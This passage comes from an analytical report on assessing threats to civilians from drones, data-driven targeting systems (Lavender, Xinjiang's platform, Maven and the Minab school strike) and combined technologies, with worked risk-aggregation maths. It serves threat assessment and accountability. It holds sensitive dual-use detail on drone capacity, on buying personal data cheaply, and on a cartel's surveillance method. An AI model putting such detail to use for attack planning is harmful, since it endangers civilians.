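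Exposure depends on who is still living within range. People over 60 made up 34% of the drone casualties in Ukraine whose ages the mission knew, but only 25% of the population. Many older people could not afford to leave, had trouble moving or did not want to go. Children made up less than 2%, probably in part because the authorities had ordered families with children to evacuate. A village's drone casualties fall to zero once drones have displaced everyone who lived there.

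Casualties are more useful for setting a lower limit on capacity. An actor that carried out 29 strikes across 11 states in about two weeks has shown that it could do at least that much. The worst month is more informative than the average one, because a quiet month may only mean that the actor held back. Even the worst month doesn't show how much more the actor could have done.

### Indicators of drone capacity

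To estimate what an actor could do beyond what it has already done, an assessor needs indicators that do not depend on casualties. Five apply to almost any actor, but some are easier to observe than others.

| Indicator | What an assessor can often observe | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Published purchases, factory output, imports | Stocks, losses and secret deliveries |
| Trained operators | Training programmes, number of attacks in a short period | How many skilled operators remain |
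| Range | Distance of recorded strikes from territory the actor holds | Range the actor has not yet used |
| Degree of autonomy | Manufacturers' claims, some footage and wreckage | Whether a person or software steered a particular drone |
| Local defences | Nets, patrols, warning systems | How many attacks the defences stop |

Drone supply is fairly easy to measure when a government chooses to publicise it. Ukraine's defence ministry reported buying thousands of first-person-view drones, the main type with live video, in 2023 and 1.5 million in 2024. It put domestic production capacity for 2025 at 4.5 million. But supply is a poor guide to civilian harm. The mission verified 343 civilian casualties from short-range drones in Russian-occupied territory over more than three years. Even if the true number were many times higher, only a tiny fraction of Ukraine's drones would have hurt civilians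 there.

Tracking drone supplies is more useful for assessing an actor that depends on outside help. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, calls in UN News' *Armed drones leading cause of civilian death in Sudan war* (2026) for strong measures to stop transfers of increasingly advanced armed drones to the warring parties. If such measures worked, a drop in deliveries would indicate falling capacity, possibly months before any change in the number of deaths. But smuggled deliveries are difficult to count, and a group may have stockpiled enough drones to continue its attacks.

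Range is probably the easiest indicator to check, because investigators can map where each strike landed. Over about a year, the reach of short-range drones in Ukraine grew from around 10 kilometres beyond the front line to as much as 30. Along a straight front, that would triple the area at risk. The number of people at risk could grow by more or less than that, depending on where the towns are.

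Trained operators are much harder to count. An assessor may know that an army has a training school without knowing how many of its graduates are competent, or how many are still alive. A burst of attacks is some evidence of a minimum number of operators, but an assessor can mistake one busy team for several.

An assessment of an attacker's capacity should include local defences, because they determine how many attacks reach civilians. Farge describes anti-drone nets along Ukraine's front lines and patrols that try to shoot drones down. Outsiders can easily see the nets but rarely know how many attacks they stop. Casualties can rise when defences weaken. Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian civilians suffer highest casualties in July 2026* (2026) links the higher toll that spring and summer partly to a shortage of air defences, which Russia exploited with ballistic missiles.

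Any of these indicators can quickly go out of date. The UN humanitarian chief, Tom Fletcher, said in JURIST's *UN humanitarian chief warns increased drone use against civilians* (2026) that drone technology in Ukraine was changing "every week" on both sides. An estimate of range or autonomy from six months ago may therefore be no better than a guess.

### The spread to Mexican cartels

Criminal groups can adopt drones without a state's budget or factories. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, for a count of drone attacks by Mexican cartels. The count rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, and there were 260 attacks in the first half of 2023 alone.

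These figures are counts of attacks, so they are not comparable with the UN's casualty figures, and they include attacks on rivals, soldiers and police. Some of the early growth may reflect better reporting, but the increase is too large for reporting to explain all of it. An assessor who relied on the cartels' record in 2020 would have concluded that they had almost no drone capacity, and that conclusion would have been wrong within a year.

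The cartels may since have looked for better training. Kempkey and colleagues cite a July 2025 *Defense News* report that Ukrainian counterintelligence was investigating claims that cartel-linked recruits had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones. If the claims are true, the cartels wanted tacit knowledge that they could not easily buy along with the aircraft. But the attacks had multiplied well before any such training, so it cannot explain that growth.

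Kempkey and colleagues think that skills transferred from war zones would probably make catastrophic terrorist attacks more likely to succeed, but are unlikely to increase the number of attempts. That seems right for most groups, since skill alone doesn't give them a motive. The researchers also conclude that human skill has spread so far, but knowledge of AI has not.

### A police warning about American cities

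In September 2026, the Police Executive Research Forum, a Washington think tank on policing, warned that malicious drones were a growing threat to American cities. *AI Drones and Police Warnings* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes the forum's report and criticises some of its evidence. The forum consulted about 150 police executives, federal officials and industry representatives, and collected questionnaires from 269 law enforcement agencies.

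New York's police recorded about 23,000 illegal drone flights a month. The National Football League reported 2,800 drone incursions around its stadiums in the 2025 season. In the summer of 2026, the authorities seized more than 700 drones near World Cup matches and fan events. Chuck Wexler, director of the Police Executive Research Forum, warned against assuming that there is no threat because there has been no attack.

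However, the forum reported that there were no reports of anyone turning the seized World Cup drones into weapons, and that the United States had not had even the small drone attacks that have injured people in other countries. An FBI official told the forum that about 99.5% of the people his unit encountered were "careless and clueless", meaning hobbyists who had strayed into restricted airspace.

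SmarterArticles argues that the New York figure mainly reflects the city's law, which bans most take-offs and landings, so almost anyone who flies a drone from a park or roof without a permit adds to the total. This criticism is largely correct. Although 23,000 illegal flights are good evidence that many people own drones, they barely suggest that any of those people want to hurt someone. If the FBI official's percentage held in New York, about 115 flights a month would be by people who were not merely careless, but those people were not necessarily planning attacks.

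The police's point about detection is still reasonable, because officers would struggle to notice a dangerous drone in time among so many harmless flights. The cartels' record also shows that a lack of past attacks offers limited reassurance once drones are cheap and easy to buy. The forum's figures support a warning that American cities are exposed and that many people have access to drones, but they include almost nothing about intent, so they can't be used to estimate how likely an attack is.

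### How far AI has guided attacks on civilians

The forum's warning also concerned AI, but there is little public evidence that AI-guided drones have killed civilians in large numbers. Guidance here means using software to steer a drone to its target, not to select whom to attack. Wexler wrote that he had learned from visits to Ukraine that AI now guided some drones there, so they emitted little or no signal for defenders to intercept. SmarterArticles cites a *New York Times* account in which Ukrainian officials said an AI-guided Russian drone had killed three people when it hit a wall and exploded. The claim comes from one side in the war, and the account does not explain how the officials knew that AI was steering the drone.

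UN investigators have documented thousands of casualties from human-piloted drones. *Deadly Drones* describes operators who scanned large areas through live cameras before following cars, buses and pedestrians. About two thirds of the casualties were men, compared with 50 to 55% for other weapons in Kherson region. The investigators suggest that operators may have assumed men were soldiers without checking. Some drones had no camera and followed a preprogrammed route, which requires only satellite positioning, not AI.

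AI guidance may be more common than the record suggests, because the UN sorts casualties by type of weapon and not by how the weapon was guided. Even so, the toll up to April 2025 shows that drones can do great harm to civilians without AI. An assessor should not give an actor a low score for drone capacity just because its drones need human pilots.

Better guidance could still raise an actor's capacity considerably. A group that can buy plenty of drones but has few skilled operators would gain the most, since software could do part of the work that now takes training. Better guidance would also weaken defences that depend on detecting or jamming the radio link between a drone and its operator. A large army with thousands of trained operators would gain less from the reduced need for training, but it might gain just as much from the weakening of these defences.

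## Assessing data systems used to find, track and select people

Officials increasingly use data systems to pick out people to detain or attack with drones. An assessor needs to know how officials produce any list of names or places, and what they do with it.

### How records become a decision about a person

The process usually has five steps. The interior ministry profiled earlier, for example, first collects records such as identity cards, phone bills and camera footage. It then links the records that belong to the same person, so that a face filmed outside a place of worship leads to a name and an address. Software compares each person's linked records with a pattern that officials consider suspicious, scores the person, and flags everyone above a threshold. An official reviews each flag and approves or rejects it. Finally, the police act, perhaps by detaining the person.

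| Step | Indicator | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Population coverage | Share of people with records in the system | The records may be years out of date |
| Linking | Linkage | Share of records joined to the right person or place | Outsiders may count wrong matches as successes |
| Scoring | Error rates | Share of intended targets missed, and share of other people flagged | Rates in a test may differ from rates in use |
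| Human review | Review time per case | How long someone spends checking a flag | A long review may rely on the same bad record |
| Action | Output per day | Number of people detained or places attacked | Staff may have prepared the cases months before |

A weak step limits what most weapons can do, but it may not protect civilians from a data system. If the ministry links records badly, it will miss some members of the minority and detain other people in their place. The assessor therefore has to ask whether officials would keep using a system that worked badly.

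Coverage is usually the easiest indicator to estimate, because governments publish figures on identity cards and phone registrations. Error rates are much harder to find, and they change with conditions. Manson (2024), in Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while the US military's Maven system was correct about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Those figures are too old to describe current software, but they show why one published error rate is not enough.

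### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a territory has 2,000,000 residents, of whom 2,000 are combatants. A classifier, which is software that sorts people into categories, flags 90% of the combatants and 1% of the other 1,998,000 residents. It therefore flags 1,800 combatants and 19,980 people who are not combatants.

Share of flags that are correct = correct flags ÷ all flags = 1,800 ÷ 21,780 = about 8%

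About eleven of every twelve people flagged are not combatants, because only one in a thousand people in the population is a combatant. Even a small error rate produces many wrong flags when it applies to nearly two million people.

The classifier's maker could still truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate, because it sorts about 99% of residents correctly. Software that flagged nobody would be 99.9% accurate. An assessor should ignore this kind of figure and ask what share of the flags are correct.

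The answer depends heavily on the error rate, the base rate and any further checks. The table changes one of these at a time.

| Version of the example | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,800 | 19,980 | 8% |
| Classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of other people | 1,800 | 1,998 | 47% |
| 40,000 residents are combatants | 36,000 | 19,600 | 65% |
| A second, independent check has the original error rates | 1,620 | 200 | 89% |

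The second check helps a great deal, but only if its mistakes are independent of the classifier's. Suppose a combatant sells his phone to a baker. A classifier that uses phone records may flag the baker, and so may a second program that uses the same phone number. Their agreement would be very little evidence that the baker is a combatant.

Human reviewers can also remove wrong flags if they have enough time and information that the classifier lacked. Spending half an hour on each of the 21,780 flags would take 10,890 hours, or about 27 working days for a team of 50. One person spending 20 seconds on each flag could finish in 121 hours, but could hardly do more than glance at the name.

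### Lavender and the selection of people in Gaza

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli and Palestinian outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, describes a system of the same name that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza. The investigation relied on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to an armed group. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Some officers described a review time of 20 seconds for the system's output.

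According to the officers, the army checked a few hundred of these cases by hand and found that about 90% were correct. It then let staff treat the list much like an order, and some spent the 20 seconds mainly confirming that the target was a man. They used other software to detect when he had gone home. The officers said the army allowed a strike on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. If so, even a correct identification could lead to many civilian deaths.

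The reported 10% error rate is a share of the people flagged, so it is not comparable with the 1% in the worked example, which is a share of other residents. Applied to 37,000 people, it means about 3,700 were wrongly flagged. The army did not necessarily attack all of them, so this is not an estimate of deaths. The true error rate could have been higher, because reviewers working from the same intelligence might have repeated its mistakes. One officer told Abraham that the number of targets depended on where the army set the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. Lowering that threshold would lengthen the list without any change to the software.

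The army rejects much of this account. In a statement to the *Guardian*, it denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said it "is not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It also said its rules require analysts to check independently that each target is lawful.

Both sides therefore agree that the army had a database combining intelligence on suspected militants, but they disagree about whether software scored people and how carefully analysts checked the results. The officers' account is serious evidence because it is detailed and several of them agree on the main points. However, the figures of 90% and 20 seconds come from interviews and are not backed by published logs or test results, so an assessor should treat them as reported values and test a range of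 values around each.

### Predictive policing in Xinjiang

China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform shows how a data system can harm civilians without any weapon. Police in Xinjiang, a north-western region that is home to the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples, have used it to combine records and identify people to investigate. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch obtained a mobile app that officials used with the platform, and reverse-engineered it with help from a security company. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), its report on the app, describes the behaviour that officials had to record or investigate, including using too much electricity, avoiding the front door and driving a car registered to someone else.

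*China Cables* (2019), published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, includes a leaked police bulletin with unusually precise figures for the action step. In one week of June 2017, the platform produced the names of 24,412 suspicious people in southern Xinjiang, about 3,500 a day. Authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and criminally detained another 706, so about two thirds of the people flagged lost their liberty.

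An assessor could easily misuse the base-rate calculation here. In the Gaza example, a flag is wrong if the person is not a combatant. In Xinjiang, the app's categories covered much lawful behaviour, so it could flag someone who had broken no law and still work as its designers intended. Reducing the error rate would not have helped someone the police wanted to investigate for using a banned messaging app, and a more accurate system might have found more such people. Where the purpose is persecution, better technology increases the harm, so the assessor has to examine the categories as well as the error rates.

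The app and the bulletin support each other, and in 2022 the UN human rights office found a pattern of arbitrary detention that may amount to crimes against humanity. China's government rejected that finding, called the leaked documents fabricated, and describes the centres as vocational schools that helped to prevent terrorism. It seems well established that the platform helped police select people for detention. It is much less clear how often the platform changed who was detained, because local officials also used informants and could have detained many of the same people without it. The evidence mostly dates from 2016 to 2019, so it is a poor guide to how the platform works now.

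### Maven and the strike on Minab

Maven differs from the other two cases because its best-known failure involved a place rather than a person. The Maven Smart System, supplied by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose and manage targets. Its use grew quickly after a five-year contract in 2024 allowed the Pentagon to extend it to thousands of users at five major commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) described an American army corps that used Maven in exercises, where its targeting team of about 20 people did work comparable to that of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

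The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. The first day's total averages about one target every 86 seconds, but the time spent reviewing each target can't be inferred from that rate, because many teams can work at once and may prepare targets before a war starts. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, describes the time available for review as "exceedingly small" but gives no number.

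One of the strikes that day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media put it at 168, according to Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), and Iranian officials have said more than 175. Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) described an early American finding that a US "targeting error" was responsible.

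#### What went wrong

Most published explanations start with an outdated record. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian military compound. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises what officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg. They said American databases still listed the site as a military facility, although satellite images had shown that the school was walled off from the compound and had its own entrances and a playground. Human Rights Watch cites a report that officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, took the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

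According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, some analysts had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Of the five steps, collection had worked but linking had failed. The United States had information that could have saved the children, but the people choosing targets apparently did not see it.

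The same summary reports that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence. If both accounts are right, the staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not think it had promised. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) also lists reliance on AI-assisted targeting as a contributing cause, alongside old intelligence and images.

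AI's role in the strike is harder to judge. The record was wrong years before the war, and an officer using a paper map based on the same database could have chosen the same building. But the pace of the campaign left less time to notice the mistake, and staff who trusted the software had less reason to look for one. Maven also reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The public evidence suggests that the outdated record was the main cause and that reliance on AI was one reason nobody caught the error.

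American leaders have given different accounts of the strike on a school in Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified in May that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports both statements and the earlier internal finding that American forces were probably responsible.

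A UN fact-finding mission disagreed with both men in September. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe American forces had carried out the strike. The mission said the school was next to a naval complex of Iran's Revolutionary Guards but was clearly identifiable as civilian, and it found no evidence of military use. Even if Cooper is right that the neighbouring base was active, that would not have made a walled-off school a lawful target.

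#### The state of the inquiry

The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. It opened an independent inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but it delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN account in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for the results within a week, and the Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), published by the strongly partisan outlet Crust News, relays a Bloomberg account that the report had been nearly complete for months by October. According to that account, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff that the report would not appear until after the elections on 3 November at the earliest.

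Most of the detail about databases and Maven therefore comes from unnamed officials. An assessor can be fairly confident that the strike was American and that the targeting record was out of date, because the UN mission and several press accounts agree on both. The claims about what staff expected from Maven are plausible but much less certain.

### Harm without intent

An assessment based only on hostile actors would have missed the Minab strike, even if its estimate of intent was correct. In January 2026, an assessor could reasonably have put the probability that the United States would want to kill Iranian schoolchildren near zero, and the threat score would then have been near zero too.

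The assessor therefore needs a separate estimate of error, based on how many decisions an actor makes and what share of them are wrong. Errors can increase even if the actor's intentions stay the same. Suppose a force attacks 400 places a month, and 1% of them are civilian places that its records list as military. It will make four mistaken strikes a month. If new software lets it attack 1,200 places a month using the same records, it will make 12 mistaken strikes. If the faster pace also reduces checking and the share rises to 2%, it will make 24.

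Software could also reduce errors. In 1988, before such systems existed, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor recounts that investigators blamed human error. A program that compared every target with recent satellite images might have detected a football pitch in Minab. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on protecting civilians, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. He also thinks it matters less whether a human or a machine decides than whether anyone checks the results afterwards. An assessor can usefully ask whether a force investigates its strikes, because a force that never does so can't know its error rate.

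Error and intent are not always easy to separate. The UN mission concluded that the failure to update the school's record was more than negligence, because American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The officers who described Lavender also said the army knew about the mistakes and accepted them. An actor that knowingly accepts a high error rate doesn't quite intend each wrongful death, but it has decided how many it will tolerate. An assessor should record that tolerance, because an order can change it in a day, while improving the software takes much longer.

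### Who holds the data and how others get it

States own most large data systems of this kind because they can compel people to supply the records. A government can require people to carry identity cards, register their phones and show their faces at the border. It can also order companies to hand over data, pay thousands of staff to maintain it, and send police to an address. An armed group may be able to do some of this in territory it controls, but hardly anywhere else.

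A small group seldom needs records on two million people. To kill witnesses in a trial, for example, it needs only a few names and addresses. A stolen witness list also avoids the base-rate problem, since nearly everyone on it is a person the group wants to find. Population coverage is therefore a poor indicator of a gang's capacity, though it is a good indicator of a state's. For a gang, the assessor should ask which ready-made lists of vulnerable people exist and who could get hold of them.

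Some of the records that could be used to find people are for sale. For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel*, Sherman and colleagues (2023) bought records about American service members from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. They paid as little as 12 cents per person, and some brokers did little to check the buyers' identity. At that price, the seven-person group profiled earlier could buy 25,000 records with a tenth of its $30,000. The United States has since restricted bulk sales to certain countries, including China and Russia, but a buyer could still conceal where the data was going.

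Hackers can steal personal data that is not for sale. In January 2022, the International Committee of the Red Cross announced that intruders had accessed data on more than 515,000 people, including detainees, missing people and families separated by war. It did not identify the intruders. Aid organisations collect such records to help people, but the records would also be very useful to someone trying to find those people.

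Data can leak without an attacker. In 2022, a British official mistakenly sent out a spreadsheet with details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to the UK, many because they had worked with British forces. An official review later judged that appearing in it was unlikely to be the sole reason for the Taliban to target someone, partly because the Taliban already had other sources. By that account, the leak gave them little uplift. That may be right on average, but the added risk could be greater for a person whose new address appeared only in the spreadsheet.

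The Taliban were still an armed group when they seized some of those other sources. In August 2021 they captured Kabul and took over government offices and the records inside. Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 that they had gained control of systems that foreign governments had helped to build, which held fingerprints, iris scans and other personal data. An assessment of the Taliban's own technology in July 2021 would have missed nearly all of this. Where a government might fall, the assessor should count its databases as part of the possible capacity of whoever is likely to replace it.

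A stolen list becomes less accurate every month as people move house and change their phones, while a state can keep updating its own. The thief may also lack the staff to match records across files, although AI models that write software now make this easier.

A criminal organisation can avoid relying on old data by using someone else's live system instead of building its own. The US Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2025 that a hacker hired by Mexico's Sinaloa cartel had done this in 2018. The hacker identified an FBI official at the American embassy in Mexico City and used the official's phone number to obtain calls and location data. The hacker then followed the official through the city's cameras and identified the people the official met. According to the inspector general, the cartel used the information to intimidate potential informants and witnesses, and in some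 cases to kill them.

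## Modelling technologies that are used together

The Sinaloa cartel's operation depended on using hacking, surveillance and violence together. An assessor who scored the cartel on each one separately would still have to combine the scores, and the rule used to combine them can change which actor looks most dangerous.

### Four relations between technologies

One technology can replace another if either is enough to do the job. For example, a gang might find a witness's address in stolen records or in records it buys. Having both sources gives the gang a backup but doesn't double its capacity, since it needs the address only once.

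One technology strengthens another if it improves something that already works. For example, sharper cameras help face-matching software, which can already match some faces in poor footage.

A technology removes a bottleneck if it supplies something whose absence was holding back the whole effort. AI agents might do this for a biology graduate who has no specialists to run biological tools. The gain can be large, but only up to the next limit. A graduate who also had no laboratory would gain very little.

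Several technologies can also depend on a shared input, such as money, electricity or skilled staff. If a group's only two programmers maintain both its drones and its database, the group may be able to run either one well but not both. An assessor who scores each technology as if it had the programmers' full attention will overestimate the group. Arresting the two programmers would also weaken both technologies.

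The relation between technologies depends on the actor using them as well as on the technologies themselves. Software that steers drones removes a bottleneck for a group with no pilots, but in an army with plenty of pilots it mostly replaces people.

It also matters which technology helps which. The UK government's *Emerging technologies and their effect on cyber security* (2025) defines a converging pair as two technologies that each support the other, but says that this support is unequal in many pairs. Satellites in low orbit are likely to be essential to quantum communications, which use the physics of single particles to protect messages, but quantum communications would improve only a few uses of the satellites. Removing the satellites would therefore damage the combination far more than removing the quantum equipment.

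### Three rules for combining scores

Suppose an attack needs three inputs, and an assessor scores two actors out of 10 on each. Actor A gets 9, 9 and 1, while Actor B gets 6 on all three.

| Rule | Calculation for A | A | B | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (9 + 9 + 1) ÷ 3 | 6.3 | 6 | A |
| Geometric mean | Cube root of 9 × 9 × 1 | 4.3 | 6 | B |
| Minimum | Lowest of 9, 9 and 1 | 1 | 6 | B |

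The arithmetic mean is right when the inputs can replace each other. If the scores were the number of drones that three workshops could build in a day, A would build 19 and B 18, so A's weak third workshop would hardly matter.

The minimum score is the right measure of an actor's capacity when every attack uses the inputs in fixed proportions. Suppose the scores are the number of attacks a month that an actor's drones, operators and target information could each support. A has enough drones and operators for nine attacks but enough information for only one, so it can carry out one. B can carry out six. Comparing the scores this way works only if they are all in the same unit. If they are the impressions of three different experts, the lowest score may come from the harshest expert.

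The geometric mean fits cases where every input is necessary but strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another. It ranks actors in the same order as the product of their scores. If the scores are chances of success at three steps, that product is the chance of completing all three, which is about 8% for A (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) and about 22% for B (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

The arithmetic mean is the wrong rule for combining scores when an attack has three necessary inputs. The Belfer cyber index multiplies capability by intent and adds the results across a country's objectives. Adding is reasonable for national power because a country can be powerful without pursuing every objective.

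The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) likewise prefers the geometric mean to the arithmetic mean when a strength should not fully offset a weakness. It also warns that the weights in an arithmetic mean set how much of one component makes up for a loss in another, although most people expect them to show importance. If drones have twice the weight of operators, one extra point for drones makes up for losing two points for operators, even if the assessor only meant to record that drones were important.

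*Aggregation methods* (Caperna, 2023), a set of training slides for the European Commission, shows that improving a weak score raises the geometric mean more than improving a strong one. In its example, a country scores 10 for food, 8.6 for drink and 1.4 for sanitation. Adding one point to either drink or sanitation raises the arithmetic mean by 4.5%. The geometric mean rises by 4.1% if the point is added to drink and by 20.4% if it is added to sanitation. An assessor can use the same calculation to find which input would help an attacker most.

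An assessor who can't decide between these rules can try the values in between. Mazziota and Pareto (2022) describe the power mean, a formula that contains all three rules:

Power mean = (average of each score raised to the power r)^(1/r)

When r is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As r approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and for very large negative values it approaches the minimum. In the example, B overtakes A once r falls below about 0.8. A therefore ranks higher only if the inputs are almost perfect substitutes, and an assessor who thinks they aren't can be fairly confident that B is ahead.

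The method Caperna calls "fully non-compensatory" doesn't solve the problem. It compares actors one input at a time, so that a big lead on one input can't make up for falling behind on another. But A beats B on two of the three inputs, so the method would put A first. It doesn't account for the size of A's shortfall on the third input, which would stop the attack.

Rescaling each indicator so that the lowest actor scores 0 works well enough with an arithmetic mean. With a geometric mean, any actor that came last on one indicator would get a total of 0, even if it was only slightly behind the others. An assessor should reserve 0 for an actor that can't do what the indicator measures.

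### A chain of four steps

Chances of success are easier to interpret than scores out of 10, because multiplying them gives another chance of success. Suppose an unspecified project has four steps, and an actor must complete all of them. The chances are 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5:

Chance of completing the project = 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.01

One new technology raises the chance at the second step from 0.1 to 0.3. Another raises the third from 0.4 to 0.8.

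| Technologies used | Second step | Third step | Whole project | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.01 | None |
| One for the second step | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| One for the third step | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The separate gains add up to 0.03, but using both technologies gains 0.05. An assessor who measured each technology alone and added the results would miss two fifths of the increase. The difference might also affect whether a group tries at all. A group that wouldn't start a project with less than a 5% chance of success would start with both technologies, but not with either alone.

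The technologies don't have to interact to produce the extra gain. One triples the chance of success and the other doubles it, so together they multiply it by six. An assessor who had measured each effect separately could have predicted this. A combination that makes a new step possible is harder to predict. Suppose a fifth step is impossible with either technology alone but has a 0.2 chance of success with both. Researchers who tested each technology separately would find no benefit at that step, however careful their tests. Only a combination like this meets the strict definition of converging technologies.

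A bottleneck can cancel nearly all of the gain. If the project has a fifth step that has a 0.01 chance of success and that neither technology affects, the chance of completing the project rises from 0.0001 to 0.0006. This is still a sixfold increase, but the gain is 5 in 10,000 instead of 5 in 100.

The earlier improvements could still matter later. If another technology raised the chance of completing the fifth step from 0.01 to 0.5, the overall chance of success would rise to 0.03 for an actor that had the other two technologies, but only to 0.005 for one that didn't. Progress on the easier steps can seem harmless for years because one hard step blocks the project, then greatly increase the danger when that step becomes easier. Assessors should therefore keep recording improvements that currently make no difference.

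The number of steps also affects the result. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which applies this kind of arithmetic to the misuse of AI, recommends breaking an attack down until experts can estimate each part. But it warns that very detailed models miss routes that an expert might have allowed for when judging a larger step. Splitting a step can also lower the result by accident. If an assessor divides a step with a 0.5 chance of success into three parts and cautiously gives each part 0.5, the step's chance falls to 0.125 although nothing about the actor has changed.

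*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to cyberattacks and took the steps from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This leaves less room for dividing an attack into steps arbitrarily, because the catalogue is based on what intruders have done. No such catalogue covers the joint use of drones, biotechnology and data systems, so an assessor has to choose the steps and explain the choice.

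### When the steps depend on each other

Multiplying the chances of success at each step is correct only if each number is the chance for an actor that has completed the earlier steps. People often use the average chance for all actors instead, which can be badly wrong because the actors who complete the early steps are usually more capable.

Suppose half of the groups that might attempt a four-step project are skilled, with a 0.9 chance of succeeding at each step, and the rest are unskilled, with a 0.1 chance. The skilled groups complete the project 66% of the time and the unskilled ones almost never, so about 33% of all groups succeed. Multiplying the average chance at each step, 0.5, across the four steps gives only about 6%, less than a fifth of the true figure.

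The error goes the other way when an actor has two routes and needs only one to work. With the formula for independent routes, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75

But an unskilled group will probably fail at both routes. Calculating the answer separately for skilled and unskilled groups and then averaging gives 0.59. Ignoring a shared cause therefore makes long projects look too difficult and backup plans look too reliable. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* deals with this by adding the attacker's skill to the model as a separate factor that influences several steps. For simplicity, it leaves out some other links, such as the possibility that more people might attempt an attack as the chance of success rises.

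AI can be a shared cause on a larger scale. The Federation of American Scientists points out that AI may affect threat, vulnerability and consequence at once, by helping attackers, making systems harder to understand and leaving less time to respond. If it does, multiplying their separate averages would give the wrong risk estimate.

Multiplying the average chance of an attack by the average vulnerability can rank targets in the wrong order when the two are correlated. Suppose town X's defences are down on half of all nights, and a group attacks on exactly those nights and always succeeds. The average chance of an attack and the average vulnerability are both 0.5, so the usual formula gives 0.25, but the true chance of a successful attack on a given night is 0.5. In town Y, the chance of an attack is 0.6 every night and each attack has a 0.6 chance of success, which gives 0.36. The formula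 ranks Y as the town at greater risk, although X suffers more successful attacks.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, cite this weakness in arguing that the formula should not guide defence spending at all. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), however, found it suitable to treat risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. The two positions are compatible because a function doesn't have to be a simple product. An assessor can keep the three terms and still model how they affect each other.

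#### Attackers who do research

Attackers also choose what to do after learning things that the defender doesn't know. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which an attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either.

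A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose plan B and recommends protecting its target. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, they will use B if it will, which has a 60% chance, and switch to A if it won't. Protecting only B's target would then save an expected 540,000 lives, while protecting both targets would save 576,000. The defender's original estimates were correct but did not account for what the attacker might learn.

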